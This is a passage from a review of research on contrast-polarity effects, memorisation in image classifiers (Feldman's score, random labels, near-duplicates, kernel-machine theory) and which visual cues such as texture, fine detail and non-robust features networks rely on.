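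The evidence for Greebles is weaker than the table suggests. When two pictures of pigmented Greebles had opposite polarity, participants were less accurate on matching pairs but more accurate on pairs that showed different individuals (75%, up from 66%). Part of the drop therefore came from participants answering "different" more often when two pictures looked unlike. After correcting for this tendency, opposite polarity still significantly reduced performance for pigmented Greebles but not for uniform ones. The difference between the effects for the two surfaces was only marginal. The blob experiment gave participants no option to answer "different", which may be one reason it found so little effect.

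Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of human and marmoset basic-level face categorization based on shape*, asked people to tell a human face from a monkey face, and a camel from an elephant, instead of telling apart individuals of one kind. They varied the size, angle and background of the images and removed colour and texture. Contrast reversal again harmed performance more for faces than for the animal shapes. Since the faces had no skin texture, unusual skin pigmentation can't explain the drop in performance. Reversed shading could explain it, and so could reversed contrast around the eyes, which the researchers had added to the face models.

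Marmosets, small South American monkeys, also did worse at the face task when contrast was reversed, and the effect was stronger than in people. So the difficulty is not unique to humans and does not require experience naming people in photographs.

Gilad and colleagues suggest that negation impairs recognition of faces more than of other objects because faces have an unusually consistent pattern of light and dark. A car's windows can be lighter or darker than its body, so a visual system that learns from many cars would record that the two differ but not which is lighter, and negation would not affect that record. The network that learned both polarities from house numbers is a similar case. In both people and networks, sensitivity to polarity may depend on how consistent polarity was in what they learned from.

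### People and networks on the same faces

Zhao, Parde and Tong (2025), in *Convolutional neural networks lack human-level robustness*, tested people and networks on the same pictures of ten celebrities. The networks were AlexNet and VGG19, a 19-layer CNN, both trained on the FaceScrub collection of face photographs. Some images were blurred greyscale photographs and others were Mooney faces, in which every pixel is either black or white. Both kinds appeared in normal and reversed polarity.

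| Faces | Accuracy of people | Average accuracy of the two CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Blurred, reversed polarity | 69.8% | 24.2% |
| Mooney | 76.2% | 37.5% |
| Mooney, reversed polarity | 53.1% | 18.0% |

People and networks were almost equally accurate on blurred faces. Reversing the polarity lowered people's accuracy by 27 percentage points, far more than the one or two points they lost on road signs, but it lowered the networks' accuracy by 73 points. The networks were therefore much less accurate than people on negative faces, even though people were far from perfectly invariant themselves.

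The Mooney faces show that polarity isn't the networks' only weakness. Turning a photograph into black and white areas removes its gradual shading but mostly keeps the order of light and dark. This alone lowered the networks' scores by 59 points and people's by 21. Networks also did poorly when Jeon and colleagues tested them on telling human from monkey faces. ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, scored 59% across all conditions, where guessing gives 50%. People scored 91% and marmosets 78%. A network trained on faces scored 98.95% on photographs of faces but 57% on this task. These networks struggled with unfamiliar kinds of face image in general, including those with normal polarity.

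None of this shows that the networks had memorised their training pictures. They had learned from one collection of photographs, while people have seen celebrities in films, newspapers and drawings, under many kinds of light. Someone would have to train the same networks on more varied images, as Hosseini and colleagues did with digits, to find out whether the gap comes from the architecture or from this difference in experience.

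### Polarity in the visual cortex of macaques

Visual information enters the cortex at an area called V1 and passes through several others to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where many cells respond to particular objects or faces. *Contrast inversion reveals hierarchical asymmetries of contrast processing* (2025) compared responses to colour images and their negatives from V1 to IT in macaques, using probes that record many neurons at once. Polarity had only a weak effect on activity in the early areas, but the effect grew along the pathway and was strongest in IT.

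CNNs showed a different pattern, representing polarity strongly in the first layer, losing it in the middle layers and partly recovering it later. One would expect the first layer's sensitivity from edge filters followed by ReLU. Many complex cells in V1, however, respond to an edge whichever side is lighter, much like a pair of opposite filters whose outputs are added in the next layer.

In the macaque, polarity had its strongest effect in the area most closely involved in recognising objects, although one might expect tolerance of negatives to increase as processing moves from edges to objects. A network that registers polarity in its late layers may therefore still capture the semantics of objects.

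Some face cells in IT depend directly on polarity. *What Makes a Cell Face Selective?* (2012) recorded from face cells while macaques looked at a face-like collage whose parts changed brightness at random. In half the cells, the response ranged from none to stronger than the response to a real face. It depended mostly on which parts were brighter than others, such as whether the nose was brighter than the left eye. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties* (2020) looked for such preferences in CNNs, using similar cartoon faces with 11 parts, which make 55 pairs. It concludes that CNNs account for the properties of cells in the anterior face areas of macaque IT, but not of those in the middle area, which have these polarity preferences.

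Earlier recordings seemed to show the opposite. In *Size and contrast have only small effects on the responses to faces*, Rolls and Baylis (1986) showed two macaques regular faces and their negatives, and recorded from 42 face cells in the temporal cortex. The cells responded almost as strongly to the negatives. The slope of the line relating the two responses was 0.9, where 1 would mean equal responses. Rolls and Baylis inferred that the cells represent faces in an abstract way that doesn't depend on local edges.

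The two results are not hard to reconcile. A negative of a real face keeps its outline and all its details, which may be enough to activate a face cell, whereas a collage contains little besides the relative brightness of its parts. A cell can also respond strongly to both the positive and the negative of a face without helping to identify the person.

### A simple model that tolerates negatives

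Baylis and Driver (2001) tested IT cells in macaques with abstract black-and-white shapes. The cells' preferences among shapes stayed similar when the researchers reversed the contrast or mirrored the picture. But the preferences changed under figure-ground reversal, which keeps the curved edge in the middle of the picture but assigns it to a shape on the other side. Baylis and Driver concluded that a simple edge-based model could not explain the cells' responses.

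These results needn't conflict with the strong polarity signal in the 2025 recordings, even apart from the difference between abstract shapes and colour images. A cell that responded 20% less to every negative would keep the same preferences among shapes, but its activity would still carry information about polarity.

Riesenhuber (2001) replied in *Generalization Over Contrast and Mirror Reversal, But not Figure-ground Reversal* by running one of the models that Baylis and Driver had criticised. The model passes a picture forward from edge detectors to units that combine their outputs, and it has no mechanism for deciding which side of an edge belongs to the object. Riesenhuber tuned four output units to one shape each and showed them the shapes under every combination of the three reversals, which made 32 pictures. The average correlation between responses to original and altered shapes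 was 1 for contrast reversal, 0.73 for mirroring and 0.36 for figure-ground reversal. The recorded cells show the same order, as do people's judgements of how similar the shapes look.

The perfect score for contrast reversal was not a discovery, because Riesenhuber had modified the model's complex cells to ignore polarity, as many complex cells in the brain do. The modified model first shifts each small patch so that its average brightness is zero. If m is the average of a patch with pixel values x, the shifted patch is x − m. In the negative it is

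(1 − x) − (1 − m) = −(x − m).

An image and its negative differ only in the sign of their contrast, so a unit that ignores the sign responds identically to both. Nasiri and Ghiasi-Shirazi later used the same principle in the first layer of their network.

The low correlation for figure-ground reversal is more informative because the design did not guarantee it. The correlation was low because the reversal also changes the local features around the central edge. Still, the real cells' average correlation was about zero, compared with 0.36 for the model, and Riesenhuber accepts that the brain may use additional processes to assign edges to objects.

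Tolerance of negatives therefore doesn't require knowledge of objects. The model would have passed the 2017 test, but its four output units were each tuned to a single abstract shape that its designer had supplied. Its tolerance came entirely from how it processed small patches.

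## Direct measurements of memorisation in image classifiers

We can't tell from a network's score on negatives whether the network depends on particular training pictures, so researchers have measured memorisation in other ways. They find that networks memorise mostly rare, ambiguous or mislabelled pictures. Memorising these raises test accuracy by a few percentage points on large photograph collections, but by almost nothing on MNIST, where networks often fail badly on negatives.

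### Random labels and random pixels

Zhang and colleagues, whose networks learned random labels for the CIFAR-10 training pictures, also shuffled the pixels of each picture in a different random order in one experiment and replaced the pictures with noise in another. The networks still fitted the training set perfectly. The networks began to fit noise sooner than photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise pictures differ more from one another than photographs of the same class do. On ImageNet, the Inception V3 CNN learned 95.20% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories, with the same training settings as for true labels.

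These results show that the networks can memorise, in the sense of fitting arbitrary labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n pictures of d numbers each. The 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures would require 103,072 weights by this formula, and the networks in the experiments had over a million.

But capacity alone doesn't determine what a network learns. A small Inception network fitted true and random CIFAR-10 labels equally well, yet its accuracy on new pictures was 85.75% after training on the true labels and only about chance after training on the random ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a 2026 analysis of these experiments, explains the problem for classical learning theory. Networks that could represent only simple rules would have failed to fit the random labels.

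A network can also memorise wrong labels while learning something general from the correct ones. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only a fraction of the labels, the networks fitted all the labels, and accuracy on new pictures fell steadily as the fraction grew. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that even when all the labels are random, the weights come to align with the main directions in which the pictures vary, which can help if the network later trains on other pictures.

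### Simple patterns first

Arpit and colleagues replied to this work by defining memorising as how a network behaves on noise, then checking whether networks behave the same way on real data. They trained an MLP for one pass through the data from each of 100 random starting points, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got some examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. With noise images, the error rates of different examples varied no more than chance would predict. If a network learned each example separately, we would not expect some to be much easier than others, but if it used shared patterns, it would learn typical examples first.

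Adding noise examples to the training set lengthened training considerably, because each one was a new item to memorise. Adding real examples lengthened it much less, because many of them fitted patterns the network was already learning.

The order of learning was clearest when some of the labels were random. Accuracy on held-out pictures peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then declined as the network fitted the random labels. Arpit and colleagues tracked how complicated the network's rule was by measuring the share of pictures whose predicted label would flip after a very slight change to the picture. This share rose sharply as the network went from learning the real patterns to fitting the random labels. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, slowed the fitting of random labels with little loss of accuracy on real data.

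The experiments show that networks don't treat real pictures as an arbitrary list, but networks could still memorise some of them. A network that starts with shared patterns can still fit the remaining odd pictures one by one. A simple pattern can also be superficial, such as "light strokes on a dark background", which is about as simple as a pattern in MNIST can be.

### The memorisation score

To find out which pictures a network memorises, researchers need a measure for single examples. Feldman's definition provides one:

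mem(i) = P[correct on i, trained with i] − P[correct on i, trained without i].

The probabilities account for randomness in training, such as the starting weights. Suppose researchers train 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of a training set. About 1,400 have a certain photograph of a bobsled in their training data, and 1,330 of those, or 95%, label it correctly. Of the 600 networks trained without it, 120, or 20%, label it correctly. The photograph's score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. For a more typical bobsled, the two rates might be 99% and 97%, giving a score of 0.02, because networks can learn to recognise it from the other bobsleds. A bobsled mislabelled as a canoe could score close to 1, since hardly any network would label it "canoe" without having trained on that photograph and its wrong label.

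This way of sampling comes from *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020). Leaving out one picture at a time would take around 100 training runs per picture for a precision of 0.1, or five million runs for a set of 50,000. With random subsets, every network provides evidence about every picture, so 4,000 networks each were enough for MNIST and CIFAR-100, and 2,000 for ImageNet. The scores describe networks trained on 70% of the data, which have fewer similar pictures to learn from than networks trained on all of it. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a study of vision models in scientific fields, reduces computation by scoring only the hardest 5% of training examples.

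### Why memorising rare examples can help

Feldman argues that memorising single examples can be necessary for high accuracy. A class such as "bird" contains many subtypes, which differ in species, viewpoint and setting. Most subtypes are rare, so many will appear only once in a training set. If a network can't infer the label of such an example from the other pictures, it must either memorise the label or get it wrong.

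The benefit of memorising a subtype's only training example depends on how common the subtype is. In a training set of n pictures, a subtype that makes up about 1/n of all pictures will often appear once. It will also turn up among new pictures, and the memorised example helps to classify them. A far rarer subtype will probably never appear again. A single example isn't enough to determine how common its subtype is, so a learner can memorise the useful examples only by memorising the useless ones too, including some mislabelled pictures.

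Feldman turns this into a lower bound on a learner's expected error:

error ≥ best possible error + τ · m,

where m is the expected number of one-off examples that the learner fails to fit. If α is the frequency of a subtype and E is the average over subtypes,

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

A subtype of frequency α appears exactly once among n pictures with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹. So τ is the average frequency of the subtypes that appear exactly once, and each example left unfitted adds as many errors as its subtype is likely to cause. Feldman considers 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subtypes, where the i-th most common subtype has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their subtype. A learner that ignored them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible learner, whose error rate with ten classes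 is about 15%.

The argument assumes that one example of a subtype helps the network classify others of the same subtype. This is close to the 2017 account, in which networks match new pictures to similar training pictures, but the argument applies only to rare subtypes. For a common subtype, the network has enough examples to learn what its members share. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare features can also help when they occur in new combinations.

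### How much networks memorise

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and included MNIST for comparison. On ImageNet, about 32% of training pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training pictures, or 36%, scored above 0.25. Pictures with scores near 0 looked typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) similarly found that CIFAR-100 scores were lower for pictures that the rest of the training set covered well.

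Removing the 32% of ImageNet pictures with high memorisation scores lowered test accuracy by only about 3.4 percentage points. Removing the same number of random pictures lowered it by 2.6 points, so the memorised pictures were more useful than average, as the theory predicts.

Feldman and Zhang also looked for training pictures that helped networks classify specific test pictures. They calculated a training picture's influence on a test picture in the same way as its memorisation score, but used the probability of a correct answer on the test picture. They counted pairs from the same class in which the training picture had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test picture.

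| Dataset | High-influence pairs | Test pictures in these pairs | Share of the test set | Test pictures with only one such training picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test pictures depended on a single training picture, as one would expect if both came from a rare subtype. When Feldman and Zhang removed the influential training pictures from CIFAR-100, accuracy on the 888 affected test pictures fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell by 2.54 percentage points, 2.38 of which came from those 888 pictures. Pairs of training and test pictures with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. More than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of these showed different but similar-looking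 scenes.

The matching that the 2017 paper describes does occur, but it determines the answer for only a small share of test pictures. It is rarest on MNIST, where the failure on negatives first appeared. In Hosseini and colleagues' experiments, MNIST networks did worse on negatives than CIFAR-10 networks, which have a much larger gap between training and test accuracy. If reliance on single training pictures caused the failure, the MNIST networks should have done better.

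Very similar pictures lower one another's memorisation scores, as near-duplicate texts do in language models. The low scores on MNIST therefore rule out dependence on individual images of digits, but not on small groups of similar ones.

### Near-duplicates and fresh test sets

The presence of near-identical pictures is also relevant to the claim that test pictures lie close to training pictures. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) looked for copies in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used a trained CNN to find the most similar training picture for each test picture, and one person then inspected the pairs. They counted two pictures as duplicates if one was a copy of the other, even with a change in colour, position or scale, or if they were different pictures that a viewer could tell apart only at a second glance. Of the 10,000 test pictures in each dataset, 286 in CIFAR-10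 and 891 in CIFAR-100 had a duplicate in the training set.

ResNet-110, a 110-layer CNN, misclassified none of the CIFAR-10 duplicates but 5.3% of the full test set. On CIFAR-100, it misclassified 2.9% of the duplicates and 26.1% of the full test set. Barz and Denzler plausibly attribute the lower error rates on duplicates to memorisation, but the duplicated pictures may also have been easier than average.

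But duplicates are too few to explain how networks classify test pictures in general. The same figures imply that ResNet-110 correctly labelled about 95% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures that had no duplicate in the training set, and about 72% of those in CIFAR-100. When Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new pictures, the average error rate of six networks rose by only 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) likewise found that removing near-duplicates from test sets barely changed the scores of networks trained on much larger collections.

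Test pictures might still be close to training pictures in a looser sense, as two photographs of similar birds are, but only under a learned measure of similarity that already captures much of what is needed to recognise a bird.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected entirely new test sets of 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the original sources and following the original selection procedures as closely as they could. Every network did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. ResNet-110's accuracy on CIFAR-10, for example, fell from 93.5% to 85.2%, a much larger drop than replacing duplicates caused.

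One suspicion was that researchers had tuned their networks to the old test sets over the years. This would be a kind of memorisation by the research community, separate from a network's memory of its training pictures. But then the newest networks, which came after the most tuning, should have lost the most accuracy. Instead, the ranking hardly changed and the best networks lost the least. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the new set was roughly

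new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%,

so each point gained on the old test set was worth about 1.7 points on the new one.

How people selected the pictures mattered more. For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues asked crowd workers which pictures belonged to a class and recorded how many workers chose each one. Networks scored 11.8 points below their accuracy on the original test set on pictures that 73% of workers had chosen on average, but 2.1 points above it when the average was 93%. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later corrected for errors in measuring these percentages, which left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

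Most of the drop on ImageNet therefore came from a slight distribution shift towards harder pictures. In a small check on CIFAR-10, people did about equally well on the old and new pictures, so the shift hurt the networks in particular. Even so, the networks labelled most of the new pictures correctly, which they could not have done by recognising pictures they had trained on.

### Networks as kernel machines

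The best theoretical support for the idea that networks memorise and compare comes from a theorem in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020). Like the kernel regression in Perin and Deny's theory, a kernel machine compares each new input x with training examples x₁, x₂ and so on. Its output is

y(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b,

where K is the kernel and aᵢ is the weight given to example i. Domingos showed that a network trained by gradient descent has an output of this form.

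The proof follows the effect of each training picture on the network's weights. Let g(x) be the gradient of the output for x, a list of how much that output would change if each weight increased slightly. A small training step on picture xᵢ moves the weights along g(xᵢ), by an amount that depends on the current error on xᵢ. This in turn changes the output for x by an amount proportional to g(x)·g(xᵢ). If a change of weights that affects xᵢ affects x in the same way, the product is large, and learning about xᵢ also changes the answer for x. Adding up these effects over all the training pictures and steps gives the formula above, with b as the untrained network's output and

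K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ g(x)·g(xᵢ) dt.

Domingos calls this the path kernel because the integral follows the path the weights take during training. The result is exact for infinitely small steps and approximate for the small steps used in practice.

Domingos concludes that a network's weights are "effectively a superposition of the training examples" and that the network compares each new input with all of them at once. On this view, networks become unreliable on images far from their training data because kernel machines do. This is close to Hosseini and Poovendran's explanation of why networks fail on negative images.

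A linear classifier shows how this could work. Its score is w·x, so the gradient g(x) with respect to w is the picture x, and the kernel is the dot product of two pictures' raw pixels. For a purely black-and-white digit, x·(1 − x) = 0, because the negative is black wherever the digit is white. A training digit therefore contributes nothing to the score of its own negative.

But the kernel's similarity measure need not depend on polarity. Nasiri and Ghiasi-Shirazi's network ignores polarity by design, so a picture and its negative have the same output and the same gradient throughout training, and the path kernel doesn't distinguish between them. The theorem covers both this network and the linear classifier, so it can't explain why only the network recognises negatives, which is instead due to the difference in how their kernels measure similarity.

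A kernel can also acquire abstract features during training. Suppose the last layer computes v·h(x), where h(x) is the activity of the layer below. The gradient with respect to v is h(x), so the path kernel includes the product h(x)·h(xᵢ), which compares pictures by their internal representations. If h learns to encode shape regardless of polarity, as it may have done in the CNN that learned from the negatives of nine digits, the kernel will have a high value for a negative 9 paired with a regular 9.

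Domingos draws the opposite conclusion, that the theorem casts doubt on whether networks discover new representations. In this view, the architecture fixes the available features in advance and gradient descent only selects among them. But the selection depends on the training data, and it can determine whether the kernel compares pixels or shapes. Domingos also notes that pictures far apart in pixel values can be close under the path kernel.

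The coefficients also differ from those of an ordinary kernel machine, where aᵢ is a fixed number stored with each example. In the theorem, aᵢ changes with each new input x, because it is an average of the error signal from xᵢ over training, weighted by how similar x and xᵢ were at each moment. A list of training pictures with one coefficient each would therefore not be enough to reproduce the network's answers.

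The theorem is also too general to establish memorisation. It applies equally to a straight line through the origin that gradient descent fits to a million points. The line's slope is a weighted sum over all the points, but one number can't store a million points, and removing any one of them would hardly change it. So a model's output can be a sum over training examples even if the model hasn't memorised them, whether that means storing them or depending much on any one.

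### Recent measurements in supervised networks

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) found a way to detect memorisation during ordinary training. They gave each ImageNet picture a second, random label from a list of 100,000. While training a vision transformer on the true labels, they also trained a separate linear layer to predict the random ones from the transformer's final internal representation. The random labels did not affect the transformer, so the linear layer could succeed only if the representation already distinguished individual training pictures.

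By the end of training, the extra layer predicted about 70% of the random labels. It failed when the transformer had its random starting weights, so the information about individual pictures must have come from training. Accuracy was almost zero after the first layer and high in the later ones. Feldman and Zhang had also concluded that memorisation happens mostly before the final layer. When they retrained only that layer of a CIFAR-100 network, 38 pictures scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network.

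A representation can identify a picture even if the network would have labelled it correctly without training on that picture, so the 70% doesn't mean that the transformer memorised 70% of ImageNet in Feldman's sense. The percentage also depends on the size of the extra layer, which grows with the number of random labels.

Becker and colleagues then penalised the transformer whenever the extra layer succeeded. On ImageNet, this raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, but the penalty helped only when the transformer trained on a large part of the dataset. On CIFAR-100, which has far fewer pictures per class, the same penalty lowered test accuracy for both a CNN and a transformer. The penalty also moved some of the memorisation to earlier layers instead of removing it.

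The proposed explanation is that when a class has few examples, the features they share are often accidental, and a network that can't memorise the examples one by one must rely on those features. If this is right, suppressing memorisation can make a network more dependent on superficial cues, so memorisation and dependence on superficial cues are different failings.

### Self-supervised and image–text encoders

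Some newer networks learn without class labels, so Feldman's score doesn't apply to them directly. A self-supervised encoder learns from pictures alone, often by giving similar representations to altered copies of the same picture, such as two crops. An image–text encoder learns from pictures and their captions. CLIP, the best-known example, has an image encoder and a text encoder that learn to give a picture and its caption similar representations.

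Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, measured memorisation in both kinds. For a self-supervised encoder, they used an existing score:

SSLMem(x) = D(x, trained without x) − D(x, trained with x),

where D is the average distance between the representations of altered copies of x. The score is positive if training on a picture brings its altered copies closer together. Memorising a picture here means being more invariant to changes in that picture than an encoder that never trained on it. Invariance and memorisation, which the 2017 papers treat as opposites, can therefore go together when the invariance holds better for training pictures than for new ones.

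Wang and colleagues measured memorisation in CLIP by training models on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, with and without a given picture and its caption. They scored each pair by how much better the picture and caption matched, relative to unrelated pictures and captions, in the models trained on that pair. The 5,000 pairs they tested averaged 0.438. When they shuffled the captions of 500 pairs, those pairs averaged 0.586 and the others 0.440. CLIP memorised wrong captions more strongly than correct ones, much as classifiers memorise wrong labels. These scores aren't comparable with those for ImageNet classifiers, because they measure differences in similarity rather than in the probability of a correct answer.

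Wang and colleagues found that removing the 100 or so most memorised pairs improved the features CLIP learned, as measured by the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on those features to label ImageNet pictures. But once they had removed somewhere between 400 and 800 pairs, the features were worse than after removing the same number at random. They suggest that most of the first pairs removed had wrong captions, while later ones were unusual but correct, and so useful in the way Feldman describes. Training with five captions per picture instead of one lowered the memorisation score from 0.438 to 0.423 and raised the linear classifier's accuracy from 63.1% to 64.9%.

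The training method also affected which pictures an encoder memorised. Wang and colleagues trained an encoder of the same design on the same photographs with DINO, a self-supervised method. Its average SSLMem was 0.279. The paper reports a lower average for CLIP's image encoder, 0.209 in one place and 0.168 in another. The two encoders shared only 47 of their 500 most memorised pictures. A picture's memorisation score therefore depends partly on what the network has to learn from it.

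## Tests of which visual cues classifiers use

Networks label most new photographs correctly without depending much on any single training picture, so they must use cues that many pictures share. Researchers have altered fine detail, texture, shape and colour to find out which cues matter, and found that networks rely on some that people hardly need or can't see. This reliance is the main alternative to memorisation as an explanation of why networks fail on unusual pictures such as negatives.

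### Shortcuts and overfitting

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. For example, they trained a small MLP to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily labelled new pictures with the same arrangement, but it dropped to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their position instead of their appearance.

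The star-and-moon rule is wrong, but it isn't memorised. The rule about position works for any number of new stars and moons in the usual places, whereas storing the training pictures gives no answer for a new picture. Geirhos and colleagues therefore distinguish overfitting, where a rule works only on the training pictures, from shortcuts, which also work on new pictures from the same source but, unlike the intended rule, not on other kinds of picture. They describe shortcut learning as "a failure to generalise in the intended direction".

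Position predicted the labels as well as shape did, so the network could not have learned from the training data that shape was the intended cue. MNIST likewise does not show whether a classifier should ignore contrast polarity. A rule that looks for light strokes on a dark background is therefore a shortcut only if the researchers intended the classifier to recognise negatives too.

### Fine detail

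Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, proposed that a network could do well on new photographs without learning high-level concepts because the training and test photographs share superficial statistics. To test this, they used the Fourier transform, which represents a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail.

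One experiment used two altered versions of CIFAR-10. The first kept only the lower frequencies. The second gave each frequency a 10% chance of removal and removed the same frequencies from every picture. ResNets with 200 layers were trained on each version, then tested on both altered versions and the original.

| Training pictures | Error on regular pictures | Error on low-frequency pictures | Error on randomly filtered pictures |
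|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 5.22% | 23.37% | 11.26% |
| Low-frequency | 6.35% | 7.07% | 17.09% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.47% | 34.19% | 5.90% |
| All three | 5.37% | 7.25% | 6.30% |

A network trained on low-frequency pictures mislabelled only about 7% of them, so they contain enough information to identify the objects. The network trained on regular pictures mislabelled more than three times as many low-frequency pictures, because it had come to depend on fine detail that it didn't need.

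Hosseini and Poovendran explain the failure on negatives by the distance between test and training pictures, but that explanation is hard to apply here. Most of the variation in photographs is at low and middle frequencies, so removing the highest frequencies changes most pixel values only a little. A rule that matched raw pixels would hardly be affected.

The results for SVHN were similar, but the gaps were smaller, at up to 7.9 percentage points. Depth made little difference. On CIFAR-10, the gap for networks trained on regular pictures was 20.2 points with 92 layers and 18.2 points with 200.

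Training on all three versions reduced the gap to 1.9 points. Jo and Bengio doubt that these networks learned concepts, because another alteration might open a new gap. It might, but they didn't try one, and the same doubt applies to any network, however many tests it passes. They also claim that people easily recognise the filtered pictures, but they support this with printed examples, not an experiment with participants.

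### Features that people can't see

Some useful cues are invisible to people. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

for some ρ above zero, which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is also robust if it stays useful after an attacker makes the worst permitted small change δ to each picture:

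E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ,

for some γ above zero. Useful features that fail this condition are non-robust. Ordinary training rewards both kinds, since it only measures how well they predict the label.

To find out how much a network can learn from non-robust features alone, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people. For example, they might change a picture of a dog very slightly, so that a trained network labels it "cat" although people still see a dog, and then give it the label "cat" in the new set. They treated all the CIFAR-10 training pictures this way, trained a new network on them, and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

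With new labels chosen at random, the network scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training. It scored 43.7% when each class was always relabelled as the same other class. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it scored 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with fixed ones.

The fixed relabelling gives the clearer evidence. If all dogs are labelled "cat", a network that learned to recognise dogs as people do would call ordinary dogs cats, and its accuracy would be close to zero. A rule that matched raw pixels would make the same mistake whenever it matched one dog to another, because the slight changes barely alter the pixel values. The network scored 43.7%, where guessing gives 10%, so it must have learned patterns from the slight changes that also occur in ordinary pictures of the new class. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that these patterns are real features of the data, not accidents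 of a limited training set.

Later work qualifies this account. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already accepted that both kinds could exist. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small patterns entangled with robust ones, so these features may be more meaningful than they look.

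Whether such features count as semantics is partly a philosophical question. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would sort objects by these features if they could see them. If they would, a network's reliance on the features would show that it differs from people, but not that it understands objects less well.

### Shape against colour and texture

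Psychologists have found that children tend to extend a new word to things of the same shape, not the same colour or texture. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, tested an Inception network trained on ImageNet for the same preference. They used sets of three pictures: a test object, an object of the same shape in another colour, and an object of the same colour in another shape. They gave the test object the label of whichever other object was closer to it in the network's late-layer representation.

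A nearest-neighbour rule chose the label of the shape match in 68% of 50 sets from a psychology laboratory and in 97% of 30 sets that the researchers assembled from web pictures. A system that matches stored examples can therefore prefer shape if it uses the right measure of similarity.

The strength of the preference for shape depended partly on the random starting weights. Ritter and colleagues trained 15 networks that differed only in these weights. On the laboratory pictures, the networks preferred shape 62.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, although their accuracy on ImageNet was almost identical. Ritter and colleagues also tested Matching Networks, which Hosseini and colleagues had suggested as a remedy for the failure on negative images. These inherited the shape preference of the Inception network that supplied their input, so they may also inherit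 its weaknesses.

Classifiers relied on shape much less when it conflicted with texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made 1,280 pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, using style transfer, which gives one picture the surface appearance of another. Ten people and four CNNs sorted the pictures into 16 categories.

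| Viewer | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The percentages count only answers that matched one of the two cues. Many answers matched neither, because style transfer made many pictures hard for both people and networks to recognise.

Texture is a useful cue for ordinary photographs. The same paper tested BagNet-9, a CNN that sees only patches of nine by nine pixels and ignores how they are arranged. Its five best guesses included the correct ImageNet label for 70.0% of new photographs. A network can therefore do fairly well on ImageNet without using the overall shape of objects.

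The researchers made texture useless as a cue by giving every ImageNet picture the style of a randomly chosen painting. When trained and tested on these pictures, BagNet-9 reached only 10.0% accuracy, while ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. Training on them also raised ResNet-50's share of shape answers in the conflict test from 22% to 81%, and made it more accurate on images with most kinds of noise and distortion, none of which had been part of its training. As in the 2018 experiments with negatives, the training data had more influence than the architecture on which cue the network used.

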